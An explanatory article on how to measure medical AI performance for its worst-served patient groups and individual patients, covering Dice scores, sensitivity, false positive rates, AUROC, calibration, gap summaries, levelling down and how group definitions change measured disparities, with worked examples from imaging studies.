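# Measuring how medical AI performs for its worst-served groups and patients

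## What do group robustness and instance robustness mean in medical AI?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs, users or surroundings change. Medical researchers also use the word to mean how evenly a model performs across patients. Group robustness concerns sets of patients who share an attribute, such as an age band, a recorded race, a hospital or a make of scanner, while instance robustness concerns individual patients. The main result reported for a medical model is usually an average over a test set, which can be high even when the model performs badly for one group or for a few patients in every group.

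A heart-imaging study shows how a group can disappear into an average. Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trained a neural network to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on MRI scans. The training scans came from 4,410 healthy volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the test scans from 1,250 others. For each test scan they computed a Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and they give it as a percentage. The mean was 91.3%. By recorded race, the scores were less even:

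| Recorded race | People in the test set | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,025 | 92.4% |
| Asian | 83 | 88.3% |
| Black | 47 | 86.0% |
| Other | 34 | 86.0% |
| Mixed | 34 | 84.5% |
| Chinese | 27 | 83.8% |

White participants made up 82% of the test set, so the overall mean mostly reflects their results. If the model had missed the heart in all 27 Chinese participants, the overall mean would still have been about 89.5%. The weaker outlines also led to less accurate estimates of ejection fraction, a measure cardiologists use for the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The model's estimates were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points in White participants and 3.3 in Black participants. Dice scores were practically the same for men and women, so checking only by sex would have missed the racial differences.

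The second case involves no demographic group. PET scans show tumours as bright spots where tissue has taken up a radioactive tracer. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (Kataria, Sabin and colleagues, 2026) compared five released models that outline those spots. The best model had a mean Dice score of 0.896 across 489 patients with tumours, but it missed at least one lesion entirely in 59.5% of them.

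Those figures probably overstate performance, because all five models had trained on these patients. For one model, the researchers could reconstruct predictions on patients held out of its last training stage, though it had trained on the same patients in an earlier stage. In those predictions, its mean Dice score was 0.773, and it missed at least one lesion in 67.1% of patients.

Both numbers can be true because of how the Dice score is calculated. It is twice the volume shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. If a patient has one tumour of 100 ml and another of 1 ml, and the model traces the first perfectly but misses the second, the score is 200/201, or 0.995. The lesions that all five PET models missed were mostly small and faint, and some may have been stray fragments of the expert's annotation. Such a miss has little effect on a measurement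 of total tumour volume, but it may matter a lot to a doctor who wants to know whether the cancer has spread.

### From a score to a decision

Many medical models are classifiers, which sort patients into those who have a condition and those who do not. A classifier typically gives each case a score between 0 and 1 and labels it positive if the score is at or above a decision threshold that someone has chosen.

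For example, a model might score ten patients, four of whom have the condition. Those four score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six healthy patients score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, the model catches three of the four, so its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom it calls positive) is 75%. It also flags one of the six healthy patients, a false positive rate (FPR) of 17%. At a threshold of 0.3, the same model catches all four but flags three of the six healthy patients.

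One rule for choosing the cut-off is to maximise sensitivity minus FPR, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. By this rule, 0.6 is better than 0.3 in the example. The meaning of a false positive also depends on the label. For "no finding", which they also tested, a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

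AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random case with the condition scores higher than a random case without it, with ties counted as half. The ten patients form 24 such pairs, and the patient with the condition scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), which pools published studies, reports an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so a hospital cannot use it to determine which patients a particular threshold will miss.

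The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, 40% in the example, and it affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* describes a model that detects a hormonal disorder from photographs of hands. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 and a sensitivity of about 90% at each of two hospitals, but a positive result was correct 44% of the time at one and 93% at the other. The published error rates imply that roughly 11% of the people tested at the first hospital had the disorder, compared with about 75% at the second.

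Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the condition. The ten scores above have a mean of 0.47, but 40% of the patients are ill. If the scores are meant as probabilities, the model overstates risk by an average of seven percentage points.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated for some of them. The intensive-care model in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) predicts death within 30 days with an overall AUROC of 0.897. Its calibration gap was 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race. Its AUROC also ranged by age, from 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 down to 0.853 for those aged 80 and over.

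### Two senses of each term

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines group and instance robustness in its glossary but uses both terms somewhat differently in the body of the paper. The vocabulary is not settled elsewhere either. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts 274 studies under eight concepts of robustness, and neither term is among them. It puts comparisons by age, sex and race under "external data and domain shift".

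The glossary defines group robustness as resistance to shifts in the make-up of the patient population. To test it, one changes the mix of patients and checks whether overall performance holds. In the heart-scan example, the mean Dice score would fall from 91.3% to 89.2% if the population were half White and half Black and the model did as well within each group as before.

In the body of the paper, group robustness means the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups, whether or not the dataset labels them. It is measured by scoring each group separately and comparing the scores, which can be summarized as one number in several ways. The heart model's gap is 8.6 points, between White and Chinese participants. The two senses of group robustness are related, because if a model does equally well in every group, its mean score cannot fall when only the mix of groups changes. But a mild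 change in the mix may barely move the mean even when the gap is large. Doubling the share of Chinese participants would lower the heart model's mean by less than 0.2 points and leave the 8.6-point gap unchanged.

The glossary defines instance robustness as how consistently a model performs on a particular case, or on the worst case, under label-preserving changes, which alter the input but should not alter the correct answer. For example, a tester makes one patient's image slightly darker or noisier and checks whether the result changes. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way with 40 kinds of image change. In answering questions about the images, models built for medicine lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini-2.5-flash, an older general-purpose model from Google, lost 54%.

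The paper also uses "instance robustness" to mean the gap in performance between the cases most prone to failure and the rest. Xian and colleagues expect the most failure-prone cases to be corner cases, such as patients with unusual anatomy, presentation or images. A tester can find this gap by looking at how results vary from patient to patient, without changing the inputs.

In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026), a program that outlines chest organs had a mean Dice score of 0.856 in typical patients and 0.784 in patients with a collapsed lung. *Deep learning–based CT segmentation of mandibular bone invasion* (2026) reports a model that located tumour growth into the jawbone in 18 of 20 patients and missed it completely in the other two, one of whom had bone erosion in an atypical place. In *Deep learning segmentation of paediatric brain tumours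 using diffusion-weighted MRI*, Griffiths-King, Mulvany and colleagues (2026) count such complete misses, where the Dice score is zero, as failures and report the number of failures beside the median score.

Classifiers and detectors have the same problem. The wearable seizure alarm in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (2025) caught 38 of 42 seizures, a sensitivity of 90.5%. It caught every seizure in 14 of the 17 patients. The four misses were in the other three, and in the worst-served patient it caught only half of the seizures.

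A model can pass either instance test and fail the other. For example, a model that misses the same 6 mm lesion in every darkened, rotated and blurred copy of a scan is perfectly stable but wrong about that patient every time.

One test of group robustness that Xian and colleagues propose is to edit the group label in a written patient description, say from "Black" to "White", and check whether performance changes. The test is useful but fits poorly under group robustness. Because the patient stays the same and only a word differs, it measures the model's stability under an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model whose output doesn't depend on the word could still do worse on the scans of real Black patients.

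### What developers have tested

Xian and colleagues also examined how developers had assessed the robustness of over 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad biomedical data and then adapted to many tasks. About 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, given for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. Developers used data from external sites for 9.8%, deliberately shifted data for 5.9% and synthetic data for 3.9%. The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean 16 had no assessment and five had evidence from external sites. The sample is small and predates newer benchmarks such as the one by Cui and colleagues.

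Consistency across datasets is weak evidence. Xian and colleagues object that the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Two datasets may come from similar hospitals with similar patients, in which case the second adds little to the first.

A more basic problem is that a model's average performance can be the same across datasets even if it performs badly for some patients in every one. Suppose that in each dataset, 90% of the patients with a disease belong to a group in which the model's sensitivity is 95%, and the other 10% belong to a group in which it is 45%. Overall sensitivity is then 90% in every dataset, and a developer could add a dozen more with the same make-up without detecting the 50-point gap between the groups. The arithmetic is the same if the badly served 10% are unusual patients with no group in common. Comparing averages across datasets, including data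 from an external site, won't reveal these differences unless someone breaks the results down.

The chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues shows this with real data. It mainly examined CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their accompanying reports without disease labels. On three findings, the model's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94, comparable to or better than radiologists' performance. Yet on the largest of five datasets, it wrongly classified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients. The model was consistent across datasets, and its disparities also persisted on data from other hospitals and countries. On a Spanish dataset, the difference in missed findings between women and men exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

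### Robustness and fairness

Robustness and fairness overlap. Balendran and colleagues point out that testing a model on minority groups bears directly on fairness, though FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, lists robustness and fairness as separate principles. Separating them is sensible because a group gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group values of some measure, and calling that difference unfair requires a moral or legal premise about what patients are owed.

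Yang and colleagues use one such premise when they link equal error rates to "equal opportunity", the criterion that people with the same disease should have the same chance of detection whatever their sex or race. Many people would accept this premise, but it does not follow from the X-ray data. An equally large gap in error rates between two makes of scanner would be just as much a failure of group robustness, but whether it wronged anyone would depend on which patients were sent to which scanner, and why.

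Whether a gap is unfair also depends partly on its cause. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) re-examined the heart scans and found that most of the difference between Black and White participants' images lay outside the heart, in places such as the fat under the skin. Training on images cropped around the heart narrowed the gap in Dice scores but did not close it. Part of the gap was therefore avoidable, which strengthens the case that leaving it in place is unfair.

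Sometimes a model scores higher for one group without favouring it. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) examines two opioid prediction models whose AUROC was higher in Black patients than in White patients, though the difference was clear for only one of them. When the researchers selected White patients whose baseline characteristics resembled those of the Black patients, the two groups had similar AUROCs. The Black group was more varied than the full White group and contained more people at very high or very low risk, who are easy to rank.

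A model can also be unfair when its measured performance is equal across groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) cites a model that estimated patients' future needs from their health-care costs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were. The model's overall performance was high, and the bias went unnoticed until after deployment. Such a model could predict costs equally well for Black and White patients and still direct help away from Black patients who needed it. Comparing error rates between the groups would not reveal the problem if the errors were measured against cost.

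## How is the gap between the best and worst group calculated?

Developers usually summarize a model's results across groups in one number so they can compare models. The simplest summary is the gap between the best and worst group, but other summaries can rank the same models differently.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three models that detect a disease. Of 1,000 patients with the disease, 800 are in group A, 150 in group B and 50 in group C. In the table, S is a model's overall sensitivity, and D is the sum of the distances between S and each group's sensitivity. The best value for each summary is in bold.

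| Measure | Calculation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in group A | | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity in group B | | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity in group C | | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Overall sensitivity (S) | patients caught ÷ 1,000 | **0.900** | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| Group gap | highest − lowest | 0.16 | **0.06** | 0.09 |
| Worst-group sensitivity | lowest | 0.76 | 0.74 | **0.79** |
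| Standard deviation (SD) | root mean squared distance of the group values from their mean | 0.065 | **0.025** | 0.037 |
| Largest difference from the rest | group's value against the value in all other patients | 0.147 | **0.057** | 0.081 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | lowest ÷ highest | 0.826 | **0.925** | 0.898 |
| Equity-scaled, summed | S ÷ (1 + D) | 0.738 | 0.739 | **0.762** |
| Equity-scaled, averaged | S ÷ (1 + D/3) | **0.839** | 0.775 | 0.829 |
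| Equity-scaled, with SD | S ÷ (1 + SD) | **0.845** | 0.775 | 0.835 |

Model 1 catches the most patients, model 2 has the smallest gap, and model 3 has the highest sensitivity in its worst-served group. The gap is misleading here because model 2 is worse than model 1 in all three groups. Its gap is smaller only because its sensitivity in group A is so much lower. Worst-group sensitivity doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure performance outside the worst group. Compared with model 1, model 3 catches one or two more patients in group C and 35 fewer in groups A and B.

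### What the other summaries add

The gap depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, so it stays the same wherever the other groups fall between them. The standard deviation uses every group, but a single badly served group affects it less when there are many others. With one group at 0.90 and one at 0.60, the gap is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.15. With nine groups at 0.90 and one at 0.60, the gap is still 0.30 but the standard deviation falls to 0.09. With two groups, the standard deviation calculated this way is always half the gap, so it adds no information.

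Another approach is to compare each group with everyone outside it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this for a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model's sensitivity was 0.12 higher on images taken with the beam passing from back to front than on the rest. This approach works even when groups overlap, as "women" and "over 80" do, but two badly served groups can each make the other's shortfall look smaller. If three groups of equal size have sensitivities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60, each of the worse groups is only 0.15 below the rest, although the gap between best and worst is 0.30.

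Some researchers divide one group's result by another's instead of subtracting. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*, a study of a model that predicts falls in hospital, compares each group with the largest one and counts a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. Whether a model passes can depend on whether the tester counts successes or failures. All three models in the example pass if the tester compares sensitivities in groups C and A, but all three fail if the tester compares the shares of patients missed, which give ratios of 3.0, 1.3 and 1.75. The falls study applied the rule to error rates, which is the stricter option.

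Equity-scaled performance combines accuracy and evenness in one score. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) calculated it in *FairSeg* by dividing a model's overall result by one plus the sum of each group's distance from that result (the "summed" version in the table). They considered using the standard deviation instead but found that it barely changed the overall score, which made methods hard to tell apart.

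The equity-scaled score drops whenever a group's result differs from the average, even if that group does better. It was tested on models that outline the optic disc and cup, structures at the back of the eye that doctors measure to detect glaucoma. One model had an overall Dice score of 0.867 for the cup. By race, the group scores ranged from 0.857 to 0.873, and the equity-scaled score was 0.853. By preferred language, they ranged from 0.865 to 0.908, and the equity-scaled score was 0.819. The equity-scaled score was lower for language, even though the worst-served language group did better than the worst-served racial group, because Spanish speakers, 1.5% of the dataset, had unusually good results.

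Other researchers use the name "equity-scaled AUROC" for different formulas. *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages the distances instead of summing them, and *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation. In the example, model 3 ranks first under the summed formula, but model 1 ranks first under the other two. The summed formula also ranks model 2 slightly ahead of model 1, even though model 1 is better in every group. Equity-scaled AUROC is still in use, for example in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026). Readers can't interpret such a score without knowing the formula and the group results.

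### Levelling down

Replacing model 1 with model 2 would be a case of levelling down, in which a gap closes because results get worse for the best-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to developers requiring equality between groups and otherwise maximising accuracy. If the available data don't allow a model to do any better in group C, it can meet that requirement only by doing worse in other groups. Lowering model 1's sensitivity to 0.76 in every group would eliminate its gap, but the model would miss 140 more patients in groups A and B without catching any more in group C.

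Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found that this happens in practice. They tested nine methods on two large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Some of the methods aim for equalized odds, meaning that every group has the same sensitivity and the same FPR. Three of them penalize differences between groups during training, so the researchers could raise the penalty step by step and see how each group's results changed.

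At high penalties, the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate fell to zero, but no group benefited. Any rise in sensitivity came with a rise in false positives, AUROC dropped sharply, and calibration got worse. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than simple data balancing, which trains the model more often on images from small groups.

Software extracted the labels in that study from written reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports labelled "no finding" and found that the label was right for only 64.1%. The label was least accurate for the oldest patients, so labelling errors may explain part of the age gap. They are less likely to explain the levelling down, because the researchers used the same labels at every penalty setting.

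*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, reports the AUROC gap between the best and worst groups alongside the worst group's AUROC. It tested ten methods for reducing bias across nine datasets, and none significantly outperformed ordinary training, according to a 2024 review by Xu, Li and colleagues, *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*.

A gap can also close while performance improves. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic images to the training data. On chest X-rays from a source not used in training, average AUROC rose by 5.2% in relative terms and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.

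Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained a model on about 565,000 synthetic X-rays before training it on real ones. AUROC rose in all eight groups of CheXpert patients, divided by sex and race, and the gap between the best and worst group fell from 0.051 to 0.038. In the Spanish PadChest dataset, AUROC also rose in all eight groups, divided by sex and age, but the gap grew from 0.295 to 0.315. That increase is small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who judged the model only by the gap would have rejected it even though it was better for every group.

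A newer method targets whichever group is doing worst at each step of training. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) measures disparity by dividing the lowest group sensitivity by the highest, doing the same for false positive rates, and subtracting the average of the two ratios from one. On MIMIC-CXR, the method cut this disparity from 0.335 to 0.153 for age and from 0.316 to 0.174 for race, while overall AUROC fell by only 0.007. The result is promising, but ratios, like differences, can improve because results got worse for the better-served groups, and overall AUROC may not reveal a loss in one group.

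The clearest demonstration that a small gap can be worthless comes from Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*. They compared six training strategies, including ordinary training, on a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. Balanced sampling evens out the groups in the training data. Mixup blends images from different groups, and manifold mixup blends the model's internal representations of them. The two neutralizers edit the images to hide signs of a patient's sex or age. One relies on a convolutional network and the other on a vision transformer, both common designs for image models. With patients divided at age 60, the median results over 15 findings were:

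| Training strategy | Worst-group AUROC | AUROC gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.731 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.737 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Transformer neutralizer | 0.698 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.638 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Mixup | 0.609 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Convolutional neutralizer | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

The standard deviation across groups did not differ significantly between the strategies (p = 0.32, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about a third of the time), but worst-group AUROC did (p = 5 × 10⁻²⁷). The convolutional neutralizer had the smallest gap, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues, who developed that type of neutralizer, reported a similar gap between age groups (0.022) with a worst-group AUROC of 0.765, so a useful model and a useless one can have nearly the same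 gap.

The study is weaker evidence about which strategy is best, because the researchers trained both mixup models for half as many rounds as the ordinary model and on smaller batches of images. These differences may explain some of the mixup models' poor performance.

One safeguard is to accept a smaller gap only if performance has fallen by no more than a margin chosen in advance. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to classifiers that included simulations of quantum computing. On photographs of skin lesions, one of the models with the smallest gaps failed the test because it had become worse overall at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

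Their margin applies to overall performance, so it could miss a large loss in a small group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which no group's performance may get worse. It bases the standard on two principles of medical ethics, doing what is best for patients and avoiding harm.

### Equal results or the best worst result?

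Supporters of equal performance can also appeal to justice, a third principle of medical ethics. Solomon and colleagues argue that unequal results across groups violate this principle because they lead to unequal care. Equality can matter even when everyone gains, since a tool that helps well-served patients most will widen existing differences in health. A gap is also a useful warning, because when a model detects a disease much more reliably in one group than in another, better data or training might bring the worse-served group closer to the better-served one.

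The main alternative is minimax fairness, which means choosing the model whose highest group error is as low as possible. Zhang and colleagues give several arguments for it. A developer who has such a model can always equalise the groups by worsening results for the better-served ones, but it is much harder to start with an equal model and reach the best possible worst-group result. Equality on one measure can also rule out equality on another. For example, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't be well calibrated in every group and also have equal error rates. Minimax fairness avoids this conflict, although someone must still choose which error to measure.

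Equalising error rates can shift the effective decision threshold for some groups away from the one that clinical guidelines recommend. Some gaps may also reflect harder cases, such as older patients with several illnesses, and forcing equality could then leave everyone worse off.

Closing the gap by making a model worse for the groups it serves better (levelling down) is very hard to defend when no other group benefits. This is usually the case in diagnosis, where missing more cancers in group A does nothing for patients in group C. The case for equality is stronger when a model allocates something scarce, such as places on a care programme, because a place that goes to one patient is not available to another.

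Minimax fairness also has a weakness, because it gives the worst-served group absolute priority. To prefer model 3 to model 1, a hospital would have to count each additional patient detected in group C as worth about 23 in the other groups. Zhang and colleagues also recommend a weaker rule, which is to choose a model for which no group could do better without another doing worse. In the example, this rule excludes model 2 but allows both models 1 and 3. The choice between them depends on how much extra weight the worst-served patients should get.

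### How the choice of groups changes the gap

All of these summaries depend on how the tester divides patients into groups. Age has no natural dividing lines, and *Fair Enough?* (2023) lists the choice of age bands as an open problem because it can change how much bias a tester finds. In the chest X-ray studies above, Solomon and colleagues used two age groups, Franco and colleagues used three, and Zhang and colleagues used four.

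Suppose a model has these results:

| Age | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 40 to 59 | 300 | 0.90 |
| 60 to 79 | 400 | 0.86 |
| 80 and over | 200 | 0.70 |

For the same model and patients, the gap depends on how the patients are grouped. With four groups, the gap is 0.24. With two groups divided at age 60, the sensitivities are 0.91 and 0.81, so the gap is 0.10. Dividing them at age 80 instead raises the gap to 0.185.

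The sensitivity of a merged group is a weighted average of its parts' sensitivities, so merging groups can never widen the gap in sensitivity. Merging can widen a gap in AUROC, because it creates new pairs of patients to compare. The summed equity-scaled score can change when a group is split, even if the gap stays the same. Splitting group A in the first example into two halves with identical sensitivity would lower model 1's score from 0.738 to 0.726.

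Comparing gaps across attributes or studies is risky because the size of a gap depends on which groups are compared. In the PadChest data, Yang and colleagues found larger differences by age than by sex. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 20 percentage points between age groups for 45 of 48 findings. For age, they compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80. The model's performance may well vary more by age than by sex, but the choice of such extreme age groups probably exaggerates the contrast.

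The gap depends on which attributes define the groups, even when the number of groups is the same. On CheXpert, the ordinary model that Moroianu and colleagues used for comparison had a gap of 0.051 across eight groups defined by sex and race, and 0.114 across eight groups defined by sex and age.

*Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning* reports results for a model that screens eye images for 38 diseases, with patients divided into age groups in four different ways. The average disparities for the four divisions were 44.3%, 38.4%, 24.4% and 14.8%. The division with the lowest average disparity also had the highest maximum disparity, 185%.

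Broad racial categories can hide differences in the same way. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined five risk scores in 418,000 emergency department visits. American health records typically code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", so the researchers used 26 narrower groups. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that differences within a broad category were often larger than those between categories.

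A tester can also search for the division of patients that shows the largest gap. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) does this for skin tone in face analysis, choosing cut points that make the groups differ as much as possible. This can uncover a problem that standard bands would hide. But the largest gap among many possible divisions will be partly due to chance, so a tester should check it on new patients before treating it as a measurement.

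## Does the worst-served group depend on the performance measure?

Which group is worst served often depends on the performance measure. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups but miss more disease in one and raise more false alarms in the other. Some measures also change with how common a disease is in a group, or with how many patients the group contains, even if the model works equally well for everyone.

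### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a model scores patients on an open-ended scale, as many classifiers do before converting the score to a number between 0 and 1. In group A, the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of patients with the disease follow N(1.5,1). Group B's scores are distributed 0.5 higher, so they follow N(0.5,1) for healthy patients and N(2,1) for patients with the disease.

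In group A, the score of a random patient with the disease minus that of a random healthy patient has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In group B, the extra 0.5 in both scores cancels out, so the AUROC is also 0.856.

The extra 0.5 doesn't cancel out when the model compares each score with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, the results are:

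| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Sensitivity | Φ(1.5 − 1.0) = 0.69 | Φ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.84 |
| FPR | 1 − Φ(1.0 − 0) = 0.16 | 1 − Φ(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.31 |
| Sensitivity minus FPR | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Group A has lower sensitivity and group B has a higher false positive rate, so which group is worse served depends on the measure. Moving the shared threshold changes the size of these gaps but never their direction.

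Deciding which group is worse off overall requires weighing missed cases against false alarms. If each group has 1,000 patients and a base rate of 20%, the model misses 62 cases in group A and 32 in group B, but raises 127 false alarms in group A and 247 in group B. Group A therefore has 30 more missed cases, and group B has 120 more false alarms. Group A is worse served if a missed case does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, and group B is if it does less. With a base rate of 5% in both groups, this threshold rises to 19 times.

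*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports the AUROC gap alongside the larger of the sensitivity and FPR gaps. In the example, these are 0 and 0.15. A reader could detect the problem from the second number, but couldn't tell which group has which error.

A queue can also be unfair when the groups have equal AUROCs. Suppose a hospital uses the scores to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first. A healthy patient from group B would go ahead of a patient with the disease from group A 24% of the time, but a healthy patient from group A would go ahead of a patient with the disease from group B only 8% of the time. An AUROC calculated separately for each group leaves out these comparisons between groups.

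### The underdiagnosis dispute

The difference between ranking and error rates mattered in a dispute about chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on each of three large public datasets and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They focused on the label "no finding" and defined underdiagnosis as classifying a sick patient as healthy.

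On MIMIC-CXR, the models underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other patients. Some overlapping groups had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than white women. The researchers warned that a hospital using such a model to prioritise patients could delay care for people whom doctors already underdiagnose. In the ChestX-ray14 dataset, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates.

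The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were selectively classifying these patients as healthy, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. Their reasoning is sound, but a shift in a group's scores would produce the same pattern even if the model ranked patients equally well in every group. Yang and colleagues later found the same inverse relationship in CheXzero.

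The order of the groups reversed when the measure was the share of patients classified as healthy who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Fewer young patients were ill in the first place, so a young patient with a "no finding" result was more likely to be healthy than an older one, even though the models were more likely to miss illness in young patients who were sick.

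In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that we should expect unequal error rates when groups with different ages and diseases share one threshold. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. They argued that the study could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, but did not claim that the models were fair.

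Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared ranking and error rates directly in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They set one threshold for each model and label so that the overall false-positive rate was 20%. The table gives their results on MIMIC-CXR for "no finding" and for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. "Missed" is the share of images with disease that the model classified as clear, and "false alarms" is the share of clear images that it classified as showing disease.

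| Result | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| "No finding": missed | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| "No finding": false alarms | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| Effusion: AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Effusion: missed | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Effusion: false alarms | 22% | 20% | 15% |

For effusion, Black patients had the highest AUROC and the fewest false alarms, but the model also missed the most disease in their images. Glocker and colleagues concluded that most of the shifts meant the models performed differently across groups, not better or worse. That describes the statistics fairly, but a missed effusion can still harm a patient, and the researchers acknowledged that such shifts would have important clinical implications.

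In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found the same contrast when they reanalyzed MIMIC-CXR. They kept one image per patient and built a test set of 1,757 images in which five racial groups were more evenly represented. They measured specificity (one minus the FPR), which for "no finding" is the share of sick patients whom the model does not classify as healthy. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. The test set may have been too small to detect a real difference in AUROC.

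### A wider test of ranking and error rates

These studies examined single networks on one or two labels. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern was general. It used 702,206 images and 133 models, 117 for chest X-rays and the rest for skin lesions or eye images.

The researchers built the chest X-ray models from nine public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their output for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a separate set of images.

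Two of the chest X-ray datasets record race, and each comes from a single US hospital. The researchers compared four racial groups in MIMIC-CXR and three in CheXpert, analyzing each hospital's data separately. They used a resampling test to judge whether each gap between groups was larger than chance would explain.

| Result for the 117 models | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
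| Models with a significant race gap in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant race gap in FPR | 107 | 54 |
| Median race gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median race gap in FPR | 0.118 | 0.059 |

In the median model, the racial group with the highest false positive rate (FPR) had about 12 more false alarms per 100 images without the finding in MIMIC-CXR, and about 6 more in CheXpert. The FPR gap was still significant in 88 of the 117 models when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, so differences in these factors did not fully explain it.

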